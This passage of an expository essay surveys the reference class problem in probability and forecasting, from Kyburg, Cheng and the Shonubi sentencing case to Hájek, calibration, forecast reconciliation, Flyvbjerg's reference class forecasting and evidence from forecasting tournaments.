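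On the invented record, if the 95% intervals serve as ranges, the range is 15% to 95% for the autonomous technologies and 9% to 36% for all 40. Neither contains the other, so the forecaster uses the narrower class and forecasts "between 15% and 95%". That range fairly reflects what five cases can show, but it is not much help to anyone making a decision. A single correction to the record can also change the forecast a lot. If a historian finds that one of the three autonomous failures was really a success, the ranges become 5% to 85% and 7% to 33%. The first now contains the second, so the forecaster switches to the broader class, and the upper limit of the forecast falls from 95% to 33%.

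For classes that merely overlap, Loui describes a substitute for the missing count. Pair every home game with every game in which the batter played, keep only the pairs in which both games had the same result, and see what share of those were wins. If the two rates are x and y, the share is

xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy)

For the two baseball ranges this gives roughly 22% to 90%. For Jones, with rates of 99% and 1%, it gives exactly 50%.

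The formula relies on a kind of independence assumption, and a different one gives a very different answer. Suppose that one person in twenty is a millionaire, and that among millionaires, and among everyone else, being a Texan has no connection with being a philosopher. Learning that Jones is a Texan then multiplies the odds that he is rich by 1,881, while learning that he is a philosopher divides them by only about 5. Together, these give him a 95% chance of being a millionaire. The data on Texans and philosophers don't show which assumption is better, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of how people become rich.

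Kyburg's rules are harder to exploit than Reichenbach's. Any conflicting class blocks a forecaster's convenient class unless the convenient one is narrower or the forecaster finds a better class than both. Loui found that relevant knowledge could turn up in many parts of a database, which made the program slow but would also make selective reading difficult. Still, Kyburg's definition starts from a finite set of potential reference classes, which someone has to draw up. The set has to leave out contrived groups, such as "this technology and every technology that failed", whose failure rate would be close to 100%, and include the classes that an unsympathetic reader would have suggested.

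### Cheng's comparison of classes as models

In court, the opposing side is always ready to suggest a different class. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. She has to show that the spill doubled her risk, so she wants a low background rate and compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes, which suggests a class with a higher background rate. A jury would reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but neither side will propose one, and intuition is little help in choosing between two plausible classes. In his full essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), Cheng describes statistics as manipulable if no principle favours one category over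 another.

Cheng proposes treating each reference class as a statistical model. A class that is too broad leaves out useful information, just as a straight line fitted to data may miss a real pattern. If the class is too narrow, it reflects noise, like a curve that passes through every point in a sample and therefore predicts new points badly. Statisticians have formulas for balancing these two errors, and Cheng suggests using them to decide between the classes that the parties put forward.

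One such formula is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates the model estimates, and L is the likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed record when its rates are set to fit that record best. A lower score is better. A closer fit lowers the score, and each extra rate adds 2.

The pooled model uses one failure rate, 20%, for all 40 technologies. Its log-likelihood is 8 ln 0.2 + 32 ln 0.8, or about −20.0, so its AIC is 2 + 40.0 = 42.0. The split model uses two rates, 60% for the autonomous technologies and 1/7 for the others. Its log-likelihood is 3 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4 + 5 ln (1/7) + 30 ln (6/7), or about −17.7, so its AIC is 4 + 35.4 = 39.4. The split model has the lower AIC, so the estimated failure rate for the new autonomous technology rises from 20% to 60%.

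AIC can favour complicated models too readily when there are few data. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of cases. The corrected scores are 42.1 and 39.8, so the split model still has the better score. But the correction uses all 40 technologies as n, while the 60% is based on only five of them. The historian's discovery about one autonomous failure would reverse this result too.

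| Invented record | AIC, pooled model | AIC, split model | Estimate for an autonomous technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 failed, including 3 of 5 autonomous | 42.0 | 39.4 | 60% |
| 7 of 40 failed, including 2 of 5 autonomous | 39.1 | 39.4 | 17.5% |
| None failed | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Franklin, replying to Cheng, calls AIC a respectable option but not the only one, and doubts that it has a firm theoretical basis. He finds the preference for models with few parameters more convincing in physics, where simple laws often turn up, than in fields such as economics. One alternative is cross-validation, which leaves out each case in turn and checks how well the remaining cases predict it. Like AIC, it favours the split model on the original 40 technologies and the pooled model after the historian's correction, so the result here depends more on that one record than on the choice of formula.

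The choice of properties matters more. Suppose the new technology shares an irrelevant property with five of the 40, so that those five amount to a random draw. There is about a 5% chance that three or more of them failed, and about a 31% chance that none did. In either case the split model beats the pooled one on AIC. A pessimist who tries thirty such independent properties has about a 75% chance of finding one that supports an estimated failure rate of 60% or more, and an optimist who tries ten has a 97% chance of finding one that supports an estimate of zero. Both can then truthfully report that their class passed a recognised statistical test.

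Cheng's proposal has some protection against this, because he limits it to court cases. He concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but says a court doesn't need it. A jury only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better, and each party has a strong reason to attack the other's class. A forecaster working alone has no opponent, but could ask a colleague who disagrees with them to propose a rival class. Both could write down their classes before either looks at the data. That would bring the method closer to the conditions of a court, though both people could still overlook the same property.

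Making many predictions at once helps with choosing a class as well as with averaging out errors. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making predictions about many individuals, as John Smith's insurer does. They argue that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when there are many individuals, but cannot solve it for one.

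### Charles Shonubi's earlier trips

Cheng's best-known example is a sentencing dispute. Customs officers stopped Charles Shonubi at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in December 1991, and he passed 103 balloons of heroin over the next two days. A chemist weighed the heroin in four of them and multiplied to get a total of 427.4 grams. That total was already an estimate from a reference class, and Shonubi didn't object to it. The balloons were about as homogeneous a class as anyone could hope for, because one man had swallowed them all for one flight and they were probably filled from the same batch.

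The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and federal guidelines required the sentence to reflect the total amount smuggled. Nobody had weighed what he carried on those trips. Weinstein first treated Shonubi's own trips as the class, took the 427.4 grams from the one observed trip as the average, and multiplied it by eight. This gave a total of 3,419.2 grams and a sentence of 151 months. The guideline range for 427.4 grams alone would have started at 78 months. The appeals court rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence" of the quantities.

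Weinstein then turned to a broader class. He obtained records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. They had carried 432.1 grams on average, very close to Shonubi's own figure. The government's expert had a computer pick seven of the 117 at random and add up their loads, 100,000 times, and concluded that there was a 75% chance that Shonubi's seven earlier trips had brought in more than 2,712.6 grams. Weinstein settled on a total of 1,000 to 3,000 grams for all eight trips and imposed the same 151-month sentence. Judge Jon Newman (1997), writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Shonubi*, overturned it again. The figures were about 117 other people, and the court wanted evidence specific to Shonubi, such as his own records or admissions.

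The court never had to decide which class was right, because it refused to rely on other people's behaviour to punish Shonubi for uncharged conduct. Philosophers and statisticians have been more interested in the choice of class. Shonubi worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and Franklin asks why the judge should have compared him with drug smugglers rather than toll collectors. Model selection could settle that only with data on how much heroin toll collectors bring through airports. Franklin says people already had good reason to think that smuggling was relevant and toll collecting was not. He thinks courts should test such prior knowledge by cross-examination, since a formula can't do it.

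All 117 smugglers in the data had been caught, whereas Shonubi got through on his seven earlier trips. Weinstein asked his fellow judges how likely it was that smugglers carrying more were more likely to be caught. If they were, the seized loads overstate the loads that got through. Given the right records, AIC could have tested whether a smuggler's age or route made a difference, but it could not have tested whether getting caught did, because the data included only smugglers who were caught.

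### Outcomes that have never happened

A forecaster faces the same gap when no past technology has had the outcome in question. Suppose that none of the 40 technologies failed. The best-fitting failure rate is then zero, which gives the observed record a probability of 1, so ln L is 0 and the pooled model scores 2. Splitting off the autonomous technologies can't improve on a perfect fit and adds another rate, so the split model scores 4. The broadest class wins with an estimate of 0% whatever the new technology is like, and it would win by the same margin if the technologies were split by the colour of their casing.

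If the new technology has a feature that none of the 40 shared, the forecaster can't use that feature to narrow the class, because no cases would be left. The RNA vaccines of early 2020 were in this position.

Reichenbach's rule is no better, since every class it might select has a base rate of zero. Under Salmon's rule, the whole record counts as homogeneous because no property changes the observed rate. Kyburg's ranges at least allow for a failure. Five technologies without a failure give a range of 0 to 52%, and forty give 0 to 9%. Since the first range contains the second, the forecaster uses the second and reports a chance of failure of up to 9%.

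But that upper limit depends on how many harmless inventions are on the list. A forecaster who counts 4,000 of them, including kettles and zips, can lower it to about 0.1%. A critic who objects that kettles are irrelevant to autonomous machines would need a reason from outside the record, because the record contains no failures of either.

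## Answers that give up the single right class

Reichenbach, Salmon, Kyburg and Cheng disagreed about which reference class a forecaster should use, but all hoped a rule could pick one. Hájek questioned that hope in a 2007 paper, arguing that switching to another theory of probability doesn't avoid the reference class problem, and that a single event has no one true probability for a rule to find. Other writers have reached similar conclusions and suggested alternatives for forecasters, including a range of probabilities and a model whose record anyone can check.

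### A problem for every theory of probability

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some group of cases. Frequentists have to choose that group, but Hájek argued that versions of the main rival theories depend on a similar choice, described in different terms.

The classical theory of probability divides the number of favourable outcomes by the total number of equally possible outcomes, so someone must first decide what counts as an outcome. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of tossing two coins. If the outcomes are no heads, one head and two heads, the probability of two heads is 1/3, but if order matters, there are four outcomes and the probability is 1/4. Repeated tosses show that 1/4 works better, but that evidence comes from frequencies, not from the classical theory.

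On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out formulas for this support. In one family of them, if s out of n past cases failed, the probability that the next one fails is

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where λ sets how slowly experience outweighs an initial fifty-fifty split. If none of 40 technologies has failed, the formula gives the next one about a 2% chance of failure when λ is 2, and about 17% when λ is 20. Logic alone doesn't supply λ.

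A propensity is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. Theorists who define it by what would happen over many repetitions must say what counts as repeating the same set-up. A coin may have one propensity to land heads when people toss it by hand and another when a machine tosses it at a fixed speed.

Subjective theories treat probability as a person's degree of belief. If beliefs have to fit the known frequencies, the person must decide which frequencies to fit. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams and 60% of the other students fail statistics. Someone who sees no reason to distinguish this exam from Karl's others can put his risk of failing at 10%, while someone who sees no reason to distinguish Karl from the other students can put it at 60%.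 One person could hold both views, and neither figure uses the whole record. Dawid finds it "far from obvious" how to combine them.

Some versions of these theories avoid the choice. A propensity can belong to a single event in its complete circumstances, with no class involved. A thoroughgoing subjectivist can accept any set of beliefs that obeys the rules of probability. Hájek called such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. The rules of probability let an insurer give John Smith either a 98% or a 2% chance of surviving the year, as long as his chances of surviving and dying add up to 100%. An insurer who picks badly will lose money without breaking any of these rules. Smith's complete circumstances may fix some propensity, but nobody can estimate it without looking at what happened to people like him.

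*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same point in reply to another philosopher. It argues that calling a probability a degree of belief instead of a propensity does not solve the problem of the individual case, because it is still hard to say which objective facts should constrain the belief.

### The true probability and the one to act on

Hájek separated the metaphysical problem of which of Smith's many probabilities is the true one from the epistemological problem of which one an insurer should act on. Earlier writers had conflated the two.

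He answered the metaphysical question by denying that Smith has a probability of survival at all, apart from some condition. Smith has a 98% chance given that he is a man of thirty, and a 20% chance given that he has cancer. These figures no more contradict each other than do a town's distances from two different cities. Textbooks usually define a conditional probability in terms of unconditional ones:

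P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek took conditional probability as basic instead of defining it from unconditional probabilities. One attraction is that a conditional probability can exist where the unconditional ones don't. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, even if nobody can put a probability on the toss.

Stating the condition may still not fix a number. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, objects that two mortality tables can give different rates for consumptive Englishmen aged fifty. The conflicting success rates for vaccine projects were a similar case. Hájek could reply that a fuller statement of the condition would include the table, the years it covers and the stage at which counting began. Dawid tries starting from probabilities for individuals and working back to groups, and finds that individual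 probabilities are also relative, in this case to a body of information. In his analysis, an individual's risk has essentially one value given that information, but usually nobody can compute it.

The epistemological problem remains, as Hájek conceded. Suppose Smith wants a one-year policy that pays $100,000 if he dies. The insurer should expect to pay out $2,000 using the figure for his age, $10,000 using the figure for residents of India, and $80,000 using the figure for people with cancer. All three conditional probabilities are true, but the insurer can charge only one premium. If it conditions on everything it knows about Smith, it returns to Reichenbach's rule and has too few statistics for such a narrow class.

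Hájek's answer has a modest practical use for forecasters worried about circular evidence. Anyone can check the claim "A vaccine project that starts from preclinical work has a 6% chance" against the records. A forecaster who drops the condition and says that this vaccine has a 6% chance is adding an opinion. Keeping the condition at least shows readers where the forecaster made a choice.

### Von Mises and the single case

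The mathematician Richard von Mises rejected single-case probabilities. He defined probability only for what he called a collective, an endless sequence of cases in which the frequency of an outcome settles towards a limit. The limit must also stay the same when cases are selected by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every third one. A death rate could then describe insured men aged forty as a group, but von Mises thought it meaningless to assign any probability of death to one of them, however much the insurer knew about his health.

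Von Mises's theory removes the reference class problem for individuals by not assigning them probabilities, but individuals still have to make decisions. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that she had chosen to have a preventive double mastectomy. According to Dawid, the figure seems to come from the website of a testing company, Myriad Genetics, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age seventy for people with a mutation in either of two genes. For von Mises, this figure could describe only the carriers as a group, not Jolie herself. Yet the carriers' rate was some of the best evidence she had for her decision. If she was right to use it, a theory of probability ought to explain why, and von Mises's doesn't.

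*Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020), a more recent defense of frequentism, also limits what it covers. Hubert derives probabilities from physics, as the long-run frequencies that almost all possible starting conditions of a physical system would produce. The same kind of reasoning explains why ice cubes melt and never un-melt. Hubert accepts that some ordinary talk about probability falls outside this account and would leave it to other interpretations. Forecasts about new technologies presumably fall outside it too, since nobody can describe an industry's starting conditions in terms of its particles.

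### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes can report both rates as the ends of a range. In the invented record of 40 technologies, that gives a forecast of 20% to 60% for a new autonomous technology. This range is wide because the forecaster is unsure which class to use, unlike Kyburg's ranges, which were wide because a class had few cases.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a failure would cost a company $10 million and a precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if its price is less than $10 million times the probability of failure. At $1 million, the company should buy it, because the whole range is above the required 10%. At $7 million, it should refuse, because the whole range is below the required 70%. At $3 million, the range doesn't settle the decision, because it includes probabilities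 both above and below the required 30%.

The company needs another rule to decide at $3 million. If it prepares for the worst, it acts as though the probability were 60%, and if it takes the midpoint, it acts as though the probability were 40%. Both rules replace the range with a single number, and preparing for the worst also makes the decision easy to manipulate. A forecaster who favours the precaution only has to add one class with a base rate of 90%, and the company will act on 90% regardless of the other classes.

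Evidence may also fail to narrow a very wide range. Suppose the company learns something that is five times as probable if the technology is going to fail as it is otherwise. Updating both ends of the 20% to 60% range moves it to about 56% to 88%. But a forecaster who reports total ignorance, by giving every probability between 0 and 100%, can't learn from such evidence. Each probability moves up and a lower one takes its place, so the range stays the same.

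People also confuse a range for a group's rate with a range for an individual. Software for assessing violent behaviour may report that a person has a 20% to 32% chance of committing a violent act, with a best estimate of 26%. Dawid discusses a published attempt to show how uncertain such figures are for individuals. It used a card game in which the player wins 75% of deals, and calculated a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals and 12% to 99% for one deal. Dawid objects that the player either wins or loses a single deal, so no interval usefully describes how the result may vary. The player still knows that the chance of winning that deal is exactly 75%.

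Höltgen suggests using ranges of probabilities when a forecaster's beliefs are vague, or when methods the forecaster has some reason to trust disagree. He notes that Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern subjective theory of probability, thought such ranges suited a committee, or one person with "a kind of personality dissociation". When there is no trusted method, Höltgen uses the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty that has no probability. Some people take that idea as a reason not to give policymakers a number.

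### Probabilities as predictions of models

Höltgen's main proposal is to treat every probability as the output of a prediction method. A method reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. A weather service reduces today's weather to measurements and runs them through a computer model. Jolie's doctors presumably reduced her to a carrier of a mutation and looked up a rate. Even the 1 in 20 chance for one face of a twenty-sided die depends on ignoring everything about the die except its symmetry. Choosing the features often amounts to choosing a reference class, and Höltgen accepts that different methods will give different answers. On his account, Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model.

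He judges methods by their calibration. Forecasts for a set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen, so ten forecasts of 30% are calibrated if three of the events occur. Calibrated forecasts are useful even if no day has a true chance of rain. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes three. Carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts above 25% are calibrated as a group, and so are those below, someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 25% can work out their total annoyance from the forecasts.

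Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". People can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about. In the invented record, a forecast of 20% for each of the 40 technologies predicts eight failures, the number that occurred. Forecasting 60% for the five autonomous technologies and one in seven for the rest also predicts eight, with three failures among the autonomous technologies and five among the others. A company that insures all 40 for equal sums could estimate its total payout with either method. A company that insures only the autonomous technologies would expect one failure under the first method but have to pay for three.

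This answer works well for the insurers. It helps less with forecasting one new technology, because a set with a single member is calibrated only if the forecast is close to 0 or 100% and turns out correct. Höltgen admits that calibration is too much to hope for when someone faces only a few serious decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment, and thinks caution may be more sensible there.

He adds that a method's good record still gives some reason to trust its next forecast. He proves that if a method's forecasts are too low by 20 points on average across a large population, no more than about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 would show an average error smaller than 5 points. But a forecaster can use a sample to judge the next case only if that case resembles a random draw from the same population, and people who argue about new technologies disagree about whether it does.

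### One round of reconciliation

Two forecasting methods can be calibrated on every class anyone has checked and still disagree about many individuals. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use that disagreement to find a class no one had checked.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 12 weeks. In its old records, the readmission rate was 70% for elderly patients and 40% for younger ones. It was also 70% for patients living alone and 40% for those living with others. One model uses only age and the other uses only household. An elderly patient who lives with family therefore gets a forecast of 70% from the age model and 40% from the household model, which is Venn's problem again. The hospital tries both models on 80 new patients, with these invented results.

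| New patients | Age model | Household model | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly, living alone | 70% | 70% | 14 of 20 |
| Elderly, living with others | 70% | 40% | 14 of 20 |
| Younger, living alone | 40% | 70% | 14 of 20 |
| Younger, living with others | 40% | 40% | 2 of 20 |

The obvious checks can't separate the models. Each predicted 44 readmissions, and there were 44. The age model predicted the right number for elderly patients and for younger ones, and the household model did so for both kinds of household. The models also have the same mean squared error, 0.225. To calculate it, the hospital counts a readmission as 1 and any other result as 0, squares the difference between each forecast and the result, and takes the average.

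The procedure finds the patients whose two forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 10 points, and splits them into two groups by which model gives the higher forecast. One group is the 20 elderly patients who live with others. Their forecasts are 70% and 40%, so at least one model must be off by 15 points or more, whatever share of them came back. In fact, 14 of the 20 (70%) came back. If each had a 40% chance, 14 or more would come back less than 1% of the time.

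The household model is therefore wrong about this group. The hospital adds 30 percentage points to the model's forecasts for these patients and leaves its other forecasts alone. Roth and colleagues prove that this kind of correction reduces the squared error by the group's share of all cases times the square of the correction. Here the reduction is 0.25 × 0.3², or 0.0225, which brings the model's error down to 0.2025. A second round corrects the age model in the same way for younger patients who live alone, and the two models then agree about all 80 patients.

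Reconciliation resembles Venn's separate count of consumptive Englishmen, except that nobody has to think of the right combination beforehand. It also makes circular evidence harder to produce, because the two sets of forecasts determine the test group. A doctor who prefers the household model can't choose a group that favors it.

The models can agree and still be wrong. Both still give a 40% chance to younger patients who live with others, of whom only 10% came back, and the procedure did not correct this because the models never disagreed about them. Roth and colleagues say that they can guarantee agreement but not truth. They point out that records of wet and dry days could never distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where a random draw, before time began, fixed which half of the days would be wet. But anyone can contest a model by proposing another. A nurse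 who suspected that younger patients who live with others were doing well could propose a model that gives them a 10% chance, and the new disagreement would expose the mistake the first two models share.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* bases its argument about large numbers of predictions on this result. Each correction lowers a model's squared error by at least a minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Two fairly accurate models would need around 800 rounds and 34,000 cases to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. These numbers do not grow with the models' complexity or the amount of information recorded about each person. But the result requires cases that neither model has already used, and the two sides must accept the same data or the same way of sampling it.

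Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey, who is among the last 1% of people, for whom two reconciled models still give different answers. They can't say what his true probability is, or whether he has one. But since few people are in his position, an institution could send each of them to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast favours them.

### Why one unprecedented event is different

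Suppose one forecaster gives a new technology a 2% chance of causing a major disaster and another gives it 20%. The class of cases on which they disagree contains only this technology, so it has no observed frequency until the outcome is known. Afterwards the frequency is either 0% or 100%, which doesn't show how far either forecaster should have adjusted their estimate.

The outcome does carry a little information. The first forecaster gave a 98% probability of no disaster and the second gave 80%, so if no disaster happens, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 in favour of the first. Fifteen independent technologies with the same pair of forecasts and no disasters would raise the ratio to about 21. A disaster would give a ratio of 10 in favour of the second forecaster, but by then it would be too late to take precautions.

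The two forecasters could enlarge the class by comparing their models on other technologies, but they would first have to agree on which ones to include, such as whether kettles and zips belong. Even if they agreed, correcting the models on old technologies would improve the forecast for the new one only if it behaves like the others on the list. Roth and colleagues can assume this about the hospital's next patient because the hospital draws its patients from much the same population every month. The forecasters can't assume it about an unprecedented technology, because they were already arguing about whether it would behave like the others.

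## The case for starting from base rates

Most forecasts concern things more familiar than a new technology, such as a railway or a school course. Many people have built or written one before, but planners often never ask how those earlier projects went. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that this neglect was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. They urged analysts to set up each problem so that they could use all the "distributional information", meaning the record of outcomes in similar cases. If they were right, consulting a reasonable reference class often matters more than finding the best one.

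### A curriculum that took eight years

Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that Kahneman made the mistake himself. Kahneman was on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

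The expert already knew about the earlier teams when he wrote down his own estimate. Nobody disputed the reference class once he mentioned it, so the error was not looking for one. But this evidence is a single story that relies on one man's memory.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, generalized the claim, arguing that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Even a sensible plan can mislead. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of finishing on time. Every step will look safe to a planner who checks them one by one, but the chance that all 20 finish on time is only 36%. The completion times of earlier projects already include delays of this kind, so a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to imagine each delay separately.

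Taking the outside view doesn't mean discarding everything known about the case. A forecaster can start from the class average and move towards their own guess, but only as far as such guesses have proved informative:

forecast = class average + c × (own guess − class average)

Here c is close to 0 if past guesses barely predicted the results, and close to 1 if they predicted them well. Suppose the curriculum teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, the new team guesses two years, and c is 0.2. The forecast is then 7.2 years, provided the team finishes at all. This c has an advantage over the class weight w, which a forecaster could quietly adjust to recover a prior, because anyone with a record of old guesses and results can measure c.

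### Overruns on roads and railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first identifies a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. The forecaster then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far each project went over budget, and places the new project in that distribution.

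Flyvbjerg's data show why planners might need this. Adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Passenger numbers on new railways fell 51% short of the forecasts. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years his data covered. If poor data or models were the main cause, he argued, forecasts should be too high as well as too low, and the errors should shrink as forecasters learned. He blamed optimism, along with deliberate misrepresentation by promoters competing for public money. None of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed used a reference class.

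In 2004 the British government began requiring local authorities seeking money for transport projects to correct their budgets in this way. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled a class of 172 completed projects, of which 80% had overrun by no more than 32%. A promoter who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, which raises a £100 million budget to £132 million.

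| Type of project | Average overrun | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

The first project to use these additions was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for optimism and contingencies, to reach about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures and found that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The rules allowed a smaller addition if the promoters could show they had managed their risks unusually well, but Arup found little evidence that they had.

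Flyvbjerg's figures are strong evidence that ordinary cost forecasts are too low, but weaker evidence that corrected forecasts are accurate. His paper appeared only two years after the rule came in, too soon to compare corrected budgets with final costs. He also warned that large reserves can encourage overspending, so a correction could partly cause the overrun it predicts.

The reference class problem also arises in the British rules, which group guided buses on tracks with rail and those on wheels with roads. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, a scheme estimated at £100 million therefore needs £157 million if it is classed as rail and £132 million if it is classed as road. A guided bus could plausibly belong to either category, but its promoters don't get to choose. Flyvbjerg and Cowi used statistical tests to find categories whose members had similar risks, roughly in line with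 Salmon's rule, and the government published the categories before any promoter applied. House appraisers had no such constraint when they chose and weighted their comparison sales.

The method looks less impressive for information technology projects, where the recommended additions ranged from 10% to 200% and nobody had data on how overruns were distributed within that range. Flyvbjerg conceded that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, but pointed out that most projects are new only to the people attempting them. A city building its first tram line may have no experience of trams, but many other cities do.

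### An hour of training

Tests of forecasting skill provide more direct evidence. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Most were about political events less than a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them.

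In one experiment, the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of no more than an hour. It covered reference classes and base rates, along with averaging, statistical models and common biases. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, a form of the squared error in the hospital example. On the version it used, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Trained volunteers' scores were 6% to 12% lower than untrained volunteers' in all four years. In the second year, trained volunteers averaged 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39.

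Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part of the training did. In the first year, the project taught another group about scenarios instead. These volunteers learned to challenge assumptions, look for the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases, which is closer to the inside view. Their scores were 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, while the scores of the group that learned about base rates were 10% better. An hour spent thinking carefully about causes seems to have helped just as much as learning about base rates.

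The evidence for reference classes in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They ticked "comparison classes", the project's name for reference classes, on 580 explanations. The forecasts with those explanations had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all explanations with a ticked box. No other principle had a statistically significant link with better accuracy.

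Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, suggested another explanation for this result, which is that questions with a good reference class may be easier. For example, a volunteer can find a useful base rate for whether a president who has ruled for 20 years will fall within three months, but could also get the answer right without one. The project's researchers reasoned similarly about post-mortems, another principle on the list. Forecasts with that box ticked had a very poor average of 1.04, which the researchers attributed to people conducting post-mortems after forecasts that went badly. To rule out a similar problem for reference classes, someone would have to tell a random half of the volunteers to use them on the same questions.

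Kokotajlo still concluded that forecasters should use the outside view far more than they are naturally inclined to. He drew partly on an earlier, smaller tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, in which simple extrapolations of past trends beat all the human experts. He also noted that the evidence was narrow. The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly covered politics over the following year, and in Tetlock's earlier research, expert predictions became less accurate further ahead, declining towards chance by five years. The common questions about a new technology cover longer periods than that.

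### Which earlier cases people think of

Without guidance, people tend to search for precedents badly. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that forecasters look for an analogy that supports what they already expect and then stop. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's approval of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site and looked no further, although it had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

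Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to prevent this and tested it on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. For each conflict, experts listed as many similar ones as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict being forecast. The researchers then used the outcome of the conflict each expert had rated most similar as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used their own judgement and 28% for random guessing.

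In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just supplied, the expert was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time using the same analogies. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, though they made only 23 forecasts.

This was not a randomised experiment. Green and Armstrong sent different instructions to different experts. Fewer people replied when the task was more demanding, and those who did may have been better forecasters to begin with. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and on the nurses' dispute unaided experts did better than the procedure, by 73% to 57%.

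Counting more cases made the forecasts worse, which may surprise anyone who favours base rates. When Green and Armstrong chose the outcome that the most analogies supported, a method close to using a base rate, accuracy fell from 46% to 40%. Three other ways of combining all the analogies did no better. In this test, relying on one close precedent was slightly more accurate than taking a vote among several looser ones.

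In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, however, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied decisions in private equity, the business of buying companies to sell them at a profit. They found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few familiar deals. According to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, an article on a finance training site, Lovallo had expected investors to estimate returns better for deals they had researched exhaustively. If so, the result is a little more credible, because he was not looking for it.

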